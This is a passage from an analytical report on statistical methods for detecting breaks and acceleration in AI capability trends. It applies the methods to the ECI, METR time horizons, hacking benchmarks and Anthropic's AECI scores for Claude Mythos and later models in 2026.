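| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | none | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

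On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey median missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, so the forecasts were useful but far from precise. An analyst who treated the Cybench forecast as the counterfactual would have found a 20-point jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave and suggests two other reasons for the miss. Many respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

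Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low because nearly all their data came from models without reasoning, a risk they had warned about. The RE-Bench comparison is rougher because the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. The 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which used the best publicly known agent software, was slightly too high.

Their intervals had a mixed record. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Scores passed 1 in 2025, about a year early but within the interval, which was so wide that this was a weak test. For a Cybench score of 90%, the interval started in April 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 93% two months before that, though Anthropic had left out three of the 40 puzzles.

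Epoch AI's September trend predicted a best ECI score of 168.8 for early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page has since listed a best score of 173. Recalculation had meanwhile raised Opus 4.7's score by about a point, so the comparable score is nearer 172, roughly three points above the central forecast. The upper limit of the interval passed 172 at the start of October, so that score falls above the interval only if the model was released before then. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 29% chance to the range from 170 to 175, more than to any other five-point range.

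Forecasts of time horizon become inaccurate faster because errors in the growth rate compound. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's gain on the AECI into a horizon of 87 hours. It also calculated that the horizon would reach about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every month, which its author considered unlikely. METR's November estimate was about one working week.

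## Testing for a step, a faster trend or neither

A prediction interval compares one new score with the old trend. A break test uses all the scores on both sides of a date and checks whether two trends fit them much better than a single trend. The main break tests differ in what they assume about the date.

### A date fixed in advance

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow described in 1960, assumes that the analyst chose the date before looking at the scores. The analyst fits one straight line to all the models, then separate lines to the models before and after the date. For each fit, the residual sum of squares (RSS) adds up the squared distances between the scores and the line. With n models,

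F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines)/2] / [RSS of two lines/(n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients needed to fit two lines instead of one, namely the level shift d and the slope change g. If a single trend holds throughout, F is usually around 1. The test also assumes that scores scatter independently around the line, with the same spread throughout.

In the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, 18 models set a new high score between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). September 2024 is an obvious date to test because OpenAI released o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, that month. One line through all 18 models has an RSS of 166.7. Separate lines for the five earlier and thirteen later models have a combined RSS of 19.3, so F = (147.4/2)/(19.3/14) = 53.5. F would exceed 3.7 by chance only 5% of the time, so a single straight line fits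 these scores badly.

### Searching for the date

Often the analyst has no date in mind, so the computer tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest F. The largest of many values tends to be high even if nothing changed. In 1993 Donald Andrews published thresholds that account for this search, and he corrected them in 2003. For one changing coefficient, in a search that skips the first and last 15% of the series, the 5% threshold (on the chi-squared scale) is 8.68, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. An analyst who searched for the best date and then used 3.84 would raise a false alarm about a third of the time.

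Andrews's thresholds assume a long series. With only 18 models, a cruder but safer correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of dates tried. If there must be at least three models on each side of the date, there are 13 possible dates, and the threshold for F rises from 3.7 to 8.5. The table gives F for some of these dates, with and without the oldest model.

| Break placed just before | All 18 models | Without GPT-4 |
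|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 35.5 | 1.4 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 53.5 | 7.1 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 1.2 | 5.6 |

September 2024 has the largest F in both columns, but dropping GPT-4 cuts it from 53.5 to 7.1. That is still above the threshold for a date fixed in advance (3.8 with 17 models), but below the threshold for a date chosen by searching the data (8.6). GPT-4 affects the result so much because it is the only frontier model from 2023 in the series, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher almost a year later. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is also wide, from 120.8 to 130.1. The arrival of reasoning models is a good reason to test September 2024, but people singled out those models partly because they scored so high.

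In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their procedure tests one break against none, then two against one, and so on, and gives a confidence interval for each break's date. Every segment needs enough observations to fit its own line, so a series of 18 models can support only one or two breaks.

Correcting for repeated tests makes real changes harder to detect. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested whether global warming is speeding up. A single test on all the data from 1970 to 2025 detected acceleration in all five major temperature datasets. To find out when the acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés repeated the test 432 times, adding a month of data each time, and set the threshold by the largest result that chance would produce across all 432 tests. With that threshold,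 acceleration was detectable in only three of the datasets. Even the single test needed a higher threshold than usual, about 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, because warm months tend to follow warm months. The errors in AI index scores are not fully independent either, so tests on those scores can also need a higher threshold.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model designs experiments for eight AI research tasks, which a separate coding agent then carries out. Its main measure is a compute multiplier, the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in the trend by running Chow tests at successive release dates, and placed it where the F statistic was largest, in December 2025. The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3.0 months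 after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

A second measure of the same runs, the final score relative to the expert's, shows no break and doubles every 14.6 months throughout. The way Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the multiplier may explain part of the difference. They compare each model with the reference closest in date, which is the human expert for any model from 2025. All runs that score below the expert's first submission on a task get the same multiplier, so it may not have reflected some of the progress in 2025 until models passed that level.

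### Information criteria, Bayesian models and placebo dates

Segmented regression fits lines with one or more breaks, and analysts often choose the number of breaks by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here k is the number of quantities the analyst estimated, and a lower BIC is better. For the 18 ECI models, the BIC is 45.8 for one line (k = 2) and 15.7 for two lines plus a break date (k = 5). Without GPT-4 the figures are 15.8 and 11.7, so the BIC still favours a break that the corrected F test would reject. The BIC counts the break date as just one more quantity, which understates how much the fit can improve by chance when the computer tries a dozen dates. The BIC also doesn't control the rate of false alarms.

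A Bayesian change-point model starts with a prior probability for each possible date and updates it with the scores, which gives a probability for every date instead of a single best one. Assuming there was exactly one break and all dates were equally likely beforehand, a rough calculation from the BIC gives September 2024 a probability of 94%. Without GPT-4, that probability falls to about 45%, and most of the remainder goes to dates between December 2024 and October 2025. The method is weaker on a short series because the prior strongly affects the answer, especially the prior on the number of breaks.

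If the same test often gives a large F on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened, it is too sensitive for the data. The placebo test should use only scores from one side of the real event. June 2024, for example, has an F of 35.5 in the table, although no reasoning model existed yet, because the scores after September affect the fit. With only the 13 reasoning models, a break in December 2025 has an F of 1.9, well below the threshold of 4.3. The ECI therefore gives little support to Jaffe and Sherburn's date, though their benchmark measures a narrower skill.

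### Corners and curves

All these methods can find a break in a series that has none. For example, the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 81 accelerate smoothly. One straight line fitted to them has an RSS of 528, while separate lines through the first five and last five numbers have a combined RSS of 28. This gives an F of 54, against a threshold of 5.1, which is about the same F as for the ECI in September 2024. Vera-Valdés proves more generally that, with enough data, a break test will reject a constant rate and locate a break even if growth accelerated continuously, so the date it returns need not mark any event.

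A large F statistic shows that progress did not follow one straight line. To claim an abrupt change, the analyst also has to compare the broken line with smooth curves.

### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI made this comparison in April 2026, using data from 2023 onwards, with a few earlier models. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1
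- a mathematics index that combines four sets of problems, from school competitions to research level
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

It fitted eight curves to each.

| Curve | Progress it describes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
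| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented line | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Acceleration with an estimated exponent |
| Exponential | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Score reaches infinity on a finite date |

A curve with more coefficients will usually fit past scores better, so Epoch AI compared the curves on how well they predicted later scores. In this walk-forward check, it fitted each curve to the scores before a cutoff, predicted the scores after it, then moved the cutoff forward one model and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had chosen the six-month prediction errors as its main measure beforehand.

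A curve can win such a comparison because of one lucky prediction. Epoch AI therefore dropped each model in turn (or each tenth of the data, for daily series) and checked whether the winner changed. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal test.

Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models showed both a one-off rise and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. For any one measure, though, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly. Each forecast used only earlier scores, but the test still involved some hindsight because Epoch AI chose to separate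 reasoning models after seeing that they did well.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. If five models came out at quarterly intervals over that year and scattered by 1.5 points around a slope of 6 points a year, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0 to 12, so a doubling of the slope could go undetected. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration. The other three measures are also weak evidence for one, because they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

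### The ECI before and after reasoning models

Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September 2026. The frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In mid-September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6, a level shift of about 4.7 points. By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, roughly three quarters of which came from the change in slope. The slope change was 7.8 points a year, with a standard error of 1.3 from ordinary regression formulas. The same formulas give a standard error of 1.0 points for the level shift. Both estimates are clearly above zero, but the formulas ignore errors that several models share.

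These lines divide models by type, not by date. Five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini and work like a comparison group. In December 2024 Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2 and was then the best non-reasoning model. Six days later OpenAI released o1, which scored 142.7. A general speed-up over time cannot explain a 7.5-point gap within one week.

The slope change is less robust than the level shift. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the ratio between the slopes falls from 2.2 to 1.3, while the level shift changes only from 4.7 to 4.9 points. Much of the difference in slope therefore comes from the flat stretch in 2023, well before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's April study had one more early point on the ECI, a score for GPT-3.5 from March 2022, but a trend with so few early models will still depend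 on each of them.

### The dispute over METR's growth curve

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they follow a roughly straight line on a log scale. The blog post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* examines whether growth might be faster than exponential. It refits the Time Horizon 1.1 results with a Bayesian item response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, then compares four curves for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four predicted left-out results about equally well. But with the straight line, the horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while with the quadratic it does so between July 2028 and March 2032.

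A simple calculation supports the post's main claim. Suppose the doubling time shortened smoothly from 5 months to 4 over two years. The best-fitting straight line would miss the true horizon by at most 0.1 doublings, or about 7%. The error in a single model's horizon is often a factor of two, so nobody could see the curve in such data. But three years later, the straight-line forecast would be too low by a factor of five.

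The post doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding, because the Time Horizon 1.1 data begin at about the point where the trend steepened, and the post addresses growth after the change that Epoch AI examined. The author did not fit a line with a break. After the author added METR's older results, the four smooth curves still predicted about equally well, but a single smooth trend fit poorly around a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That kink precedes the first reasoning models, as does the ECI's change from a flat 2023 to a rising 2024. The power-law fit did rule out growth slower than exponential.

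The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but fitting it to the data barely changed the prior estimate of that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a reason to discount such a fit anyway, which is that a time horizon can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence stay finite.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection, that the straight line on a log scale comes almost automatically from METR's logistic curve. The post reproduces the trend from each model's overall success rate alone, ignoring which tasks it solved. If the objection were right, the trend should change when analysts use another curve. In the comments, a METR employee instead modelled success rate as a linear function of log task length, and growth was still exponential. Another commenter fitted no overall curve and estimated the success rate separately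 around each task length, which gave wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author then leaned towards thinking the logistic fit didn't matter.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found about the same on a set of mathematical programming problems. A curve in which the success rate falls exponentially as human solving time rises gave similar model rankings and time horizons to METR's method.

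The METR employee's explanation is that the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, while success rates rise at a steady pace. Figures from another commenter fit this. Opus 4.5 solved 75% of the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, and Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's, so each doubling took a gain of 5 or 6 percentage points. The task spacing can explain why a fixed gain in points doubles the horizon, but not why models gain points steadily. If success rates had stalled, the horizon would have stalled too.

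Uneven spacing of task lengths is a more serious problem for break tests. In 2025 the best models' time horizons moved through the range from one to four hours, where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Where tasks are sparse, each extra success moves the horizon further, so steady improvement can look like acceleration. An analyst who finds a break in the horizon should check whether the raw success rates also change trend at that date.

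### A count of solved mathematical problems

Some changes are large enough to see without a sensitive statistical test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

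The old rate was therefore below one a year, or less than half a problem in six months. Solutions don't arrive independently, because a company can publish many on one day. But even if the 32 came in only eight independent batches, the probability of at least eight batches in six months at the old rate would be below one in ten million. Correcting for a search through all of the roughly 70 half-years since 1992 would still leave it below one in 100,000. The increase is too large to be ordinary random variation, whichever baseline or break test is used.

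The count shows that AI can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and djbinder found that only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples. The count does not measure how fast ability rose, because steady progress can also produce a burst of solutions once it passes the level that many problems require. One unusual half-year is also too little data to distinguish a level shift from a slope change. Later counts may not settle the question, because only 68 of the 100 problems remain and they are probably harder, so the count could fall while ability keeps rising.

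The number of solutions also depends on the number of attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its agents. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Most of the others were special cases. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the choice of problems can change the rate severalfold. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company released no data on which problems its agents failed to solve. Without that data, nobody can compare this model's success rate with an older model's on equally difficult problems.

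The dates in the data can also be misleading. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and their status changed only because someone had found or checked the old proof. The result of a break test on the list's status changes would therefore partly reflect when people searched old papers.

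A fixed set of problems avoids several of these faults. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems sorted by mathematicians according to significance. If evaluators gave successive models the same problems and budget, and published the failures, the results would form a series that could meaningfully be tested for a break.

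## A worked case: the Claude Mythos models in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it already had a series of capability scores that it could test for a break in trend. The model's system card introduced this series, the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported that its upward trend had steepened. Over the next seven months, AECI scores first suggested a one-off jump and then a faster trend.

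### How Anthropic calculates the AECI

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and added its own results. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the public and internal data, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score.

The test for acceleration has four steps.

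1. Score each configuration of a model separately, for example with and without written-out reasoning, and keep the highest score.
2. Keep only the Claude models that beat every earlier one. Eight models up to Opus 4.6 qualified.
3. Choose a breakpoint, fit one line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divide the late slope by the early slope. This is the slope ratio.
4. Repeat with the break at each of the three frontier models before the new one.

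Anthropic computes error bars by refitting the whole index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. These intervals are probably too narrow, because two random selections of 80% share most of their benchmarks and so agree more closely than two independent sets would. For a simple average, the spread between such selections is √(0.2/0.8), or half, of the true standard error. The factor for an index will differ somewhat, but the interval for Mythos Preview, 156.2 to 162.8, could need to be nearly twice as wide. Gaps between models are more certain than the scores, because an unusual benchmark tends to shift several models together.

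Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. It ran the walk-forward check to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

### Why the slope ratio ran from 1.86 to 4.3

With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4. In the second case, the line after the break has only two models on it, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the fit provides no estimate of its error.

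A little algebra explains most of the range. If the model at the breakpoint lies on the old trend, and the late line runs from it to the new model, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend)/(months since the breakpoint).

The same size of jump gives different ratios depending on when the breakpoint falls. A model five months ahead gets a ratio of 3.5 if the breakpoint is two months before it, 2.1 if four and a half months before, and 1.4 if a year before. The ratio also can't distinguish a level shift from a slope change, since it uses only how high the last model is and how recently the break occurred.

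The date assigned to the new model matters just as much. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 61 days before the Mythos Preview announcement. A slope of 67.4 points a year would produce a gap of 11.3 points in that time, but readers of Anthropic's graphs saw a gap of only 7 or 8. For a gap of 7.5 points, the slope and ratio depend on the date as follows.

| Date given to Mythos Preview | Late slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
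|---|---|---|
| 24 February (first wide internal use) | 144 | 9.2 |
| 18 March | 67 | 4.3 |
| 7 April (announcement) | 45 | 2.9 |

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic plotted the model in mid-March, though it doesn't state which date it used. A mid-March date also fits the other published slope. If the late slope from Opus 4.5 onwards is 28.8, that date implies that Opus 4.6 scored about 2 points above Opus 4.5, close to the expected 3. An April date implies that Opus 4.6 scored slightly below Opus 4.5, which would have kept it out of the frontier series.

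The distance from the old line is a steadier measure than the slope ratio. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than one month ahead. Moving Mythos Preview's date by three weeks changes its lead by three weeks, but changes the slope ratio from 2.9 to 4.3.

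Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points was borderline evidence of a jump. The model's published interval implies a standard error of 1.7 points. If the eight earlier models were evenly spaced and scattered by 1 point around their line, the 95% prediction interval would be ±5.2 points, slightly less than the lead. If they scattered by 1.5 points, the interval would be ±6.2 points and would include Mythos Preview.

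### Hacking tests from outside Anthropic

The evidence was clearer for hacking, the skill that had caused the alarm. Epoch AI used a hacking index called the Cyber-ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks and has a straight trend starting in early 2025. It found Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of that trend and GPT-5.5 3 months ahead, and neither model's 90% interval includes zero.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a set of flawed financial contracts. Some of these needed a correction because their highest achievable score is below 100%. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Setting the maximum anywhere at or above 50% gave much the same result.

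Some of the April disagreement arose because people were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. One was an early internal checkpoint, and the other was a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. Several evaluators had tested only the early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so critics who saw no gap between Anthropic and OpenAI were right about the model in those tests. AISI later tested the April version too. It completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If Mythos Preview and a single rival were equally able, a result at least this lopsided in Mythos Preview's favour would occur about 10% of the time. With five equally able rivals that each failed ten times, the chance is about 0.4%. Epoch AI couldn't include this result in its index because AISI had not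 published the average number of steps completed.

The CyberGym scores that people argued over in April have turned out to be weak evidence for either side. Following a note in the Opus 4.7 system card, Epoch AI raised Opus 4.6's score from 67% to 74%, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely. It suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated, and Anthropic dropped the benchmark in July for that reason.

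Epoch AI found a large jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, but it found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. The number of recorded vulnerabilities rose, but so did spending on the search for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that several AI scanners had already examined.

Later Claude models kept the gain in exploitation. ExploitBench divides an attack on a web browser's code engine into 16 capabilities, the last being to run any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic made 410 attempts with each model, half of them with reminders to keep trying.

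| Model | Average capabilities reached, with reminders | Complete attacks in 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | 5.56 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 10.80 | 132 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 10.14 | 99 |

The average roughly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, while the number of complete attacks rose 66-fold, which is the threshold effect again.

### Was Claude only catching up?

Ramez Naam found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the whole field's, which implies that Claude was catching up with its rivals. But his finding relied on a shaky conversion between two scales. Naam used Claude to do the conversion, and the result for at least one model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match that model's public score. Anthropic's own warning that few results link the two scales also supports Ryan Greenblatt's doubts about the conversion.

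Public scores later supported the argument. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds safeguards, scored well above Anthropic's own trend on the public ECI but barely above the trend for all developers.

Catching up doesn't explain the hacking results nearly as well, because the Cyber-ECI trend includes other developers' models and Mythos Preview was still months ahead of it. Catching up is also consistent with a change at Anthropic, which had been behind for some time and then closed the gap within a few months. Mowshowitz's reply that Claude models should be compared with each other addresses that change.

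If the argument is right, a developer that has caught up should then improve at the same pace as the rest of the field, so the jump in its scores should be a level shift.

### What the next models scored

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was close to the old trend line. Some readers concluded from this weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's staff had only had wide access to an early version since 24 February, which left little time for any speedup to show in Opus 4.7. Opus models are also a different class from the larger Mythos models, so they can stay on the old trend while Mythos models rise above it.

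Mythos 5, released on 9 June, gave a better comparison. In the same refit, Anthropic scored it at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9. The table starts from 158.9 on 7 April and shows the scores each slope would predict for later models.

| Model | AECI | Old slope (13.6) | Slope of 28.8 | Slope of 67.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 9 June | 161.3 | 161.3 | 163.9 | 170.5 |
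| Opus 5, 24 July | 162.1 | 162.9 | 167.4 | 178.9 |

Mythos 5 improved on Mythos Preview by about as much as the old slope predicts for the nine weeks between them. Anthropic therefore interpreted the jump as a single upward shift of the existing trend, and considered the result inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

The score rules out the steepest slope but not the milder one. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which includes the 163.9 expected from a slope of 28.8. Dating Mythos Preview to mid-March would raise that prediction to about 165.6, at the edge of the interval. Nine weeks is too short to distinguish a doubled slope from the old one when each score can be off by several points.

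METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found it consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". The tests couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR also compared it with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so part of the measured gain may date from before April.

Opus 5 strengthened the case for a level shift. Its score was slightly below what the old slope predicts from Mythos Preview, and the 28.8 prediction falls just above its 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3. It was also the first Opus model above the old line, by about 5 points. Opus 4.8 had been on that line in late May, so the Opus series made its own step, about the same size as the Mythos one, within two months. This makes it less likely that the higher scores depended on something peculiar to the Mythos class. Anthropic found the evidence inconclusive and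 promised to keep monitoring.

Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model, even though its score of 162.1 was nominally the highest of any Anthropic model so far. The choice is defensible because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically indistinguishable, but including Opus 5 would have lowered the late slope a little. Mythos 5.1 later scored 161.98, also within a point of Mythos 5.

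Differences that small mean little between system cards, because Anthropic adds benchmarks and refits the whole scale for each one. Readers estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161 from its first graph and 159 from the next, and the June card gives 158.9. The old slope also fell, from 15.7 points a year to 13.6, although both lines ended at Opus 4.6. Analysts comparing two models should take both scores from the same card whenever they can.

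### Model 2

By August, the public models no longer showed everything Anthropic could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July, describes an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

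Model 2 made an ordinary gain over Mythos 5 on the AECI but a large one on an internal test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts its AECI score 1.5 points above that of Mythos 5. The old slope predicts a gain of 1.3 points for the five weeks from 9 June to 15 July, so Model 2 roughly continued the raised trend line. On the internal test, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

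How strongly that 12.5-point gain over Mythos 5 indicates a real improvement depends on the number of tasks in the test. Without pairing the results, the gain would be 1.8 standard errors with 100 independent tasks and 4 with 500. The gain over Mythos Preview is 8 points, because Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on the same test. That drop suggests either considerable noise or a skill that doesn't track general ability.

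Mowshowitz guesses that the AECI underrates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't train it in the broad range of skills that a public model needs. That is plausible, since an index of hundreds of benchmarks gives limited weight to any one of them. A similar mismatch appeared between two released models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. They had nearly equal AECI scores and did about equally well on the original training-speed task. But on a harder version, which starts from already optimised code, Opus 5 achieved a 14.2× speedup and Mythos 5 achieved 8.4×. Someone worried about automated AI research would want to test skill at AI research directly, because a general index can stay steady even when that skill jumps.

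Anthropic did not consider Model 2 a leap comparable to the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. METR later questioned Anthropic's wider conclusions about the models the company had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

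### The faster trend that appeared in November

METR had access to still newer models for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. With the unreleased models included, AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

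This ratio is much better supported than the April ones, because it covers a year of models instead of two or three points, but it still mixes level shifts with slope changes. Suppose Anthropic's scores had followed the old slope all year, except for a single 5.8-point step halfway through. A line fitted to that year would be about 1.5 or 1.6 times as steep as the old trend, depending on whether the analyst forces it to join the earlier line. METR's central estimate is clearly higher than that, but the low end of its interval is not.

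The stronger evidence comes from the newest models. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and including them raises the estimated speed-up to 1.9 times, from 1.7 times in a recent system card for a Haiku model. Model 2 was close to the raised line in July, so the extra steepness probably comes mostly from Models 3 and 4. A lasting increase in slope is also evidence that Anthropic was doing more than catching up with its rivals, because it had already drawn level with them by June.

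The change of interpretation is based on only two models, and it depends on how they are dated. Developers usually release a model some time after they finish training it. If an analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the new models appear too early on the graph and the slope looks steeper. With a two-month delay, a gain that took fourteen months would appear to have taken twelve, and a true ratio of 1.6 would look like 1.9. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid this.

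Outsiders can't easily check how much such choices matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

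## Jumps between checkpoints during training

METR assessed Models 3 and 4 after Anthropic had finished training them. Developers can also look for a jump while a model is still in training, because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. They can test a checkpoint much as they would test a finished model.

Checkpoints give far more data than public releases. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small language models, saved a checkpoint every 200 to 1,000 steps, and collected about 1,400 pairs of loss and task score. By comparison, the frontier ECI series had 18 models in just over three years. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so 1,400 of them carry less information than 1,400 separate models would. But the developer can use them to date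 a change to within a few hundred steps, and knows which data and settings were in use at that point.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train several smaller models in the same way, and use them to forecast the large model's score at each planned test.
2. Test checkpoints at intervals chosen in advance, with a frozen test set-up.
3. Subtract the forecast from each score, and compare the gap with the forecast's error.
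4. If the gap is too large, retest that checkpoint and the one before it on fresh questions.

Fresh questions matter because a checkpoint's unusually high score is usually due partly to luck. If twenty equally able checkpoints each have independent noise of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

### From compute to loss to score

The usual forecast goes through the loss, which changes more smoothly with scale than task scores do. Bhagia and colleagues first predict the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions:

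L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain at any scale. While a single model trains, N stays the same and only the middle term shrinks. The second step converts the loss to a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Software fits all the other parameters to the small models. In a hypothetical example, the formula L = A/C^α + E predicts loss (L) from compute (C) alone, and three small models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

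| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.705 (forecast) |
| Score | 27% | 32% | 44% | 75% (forecast) |

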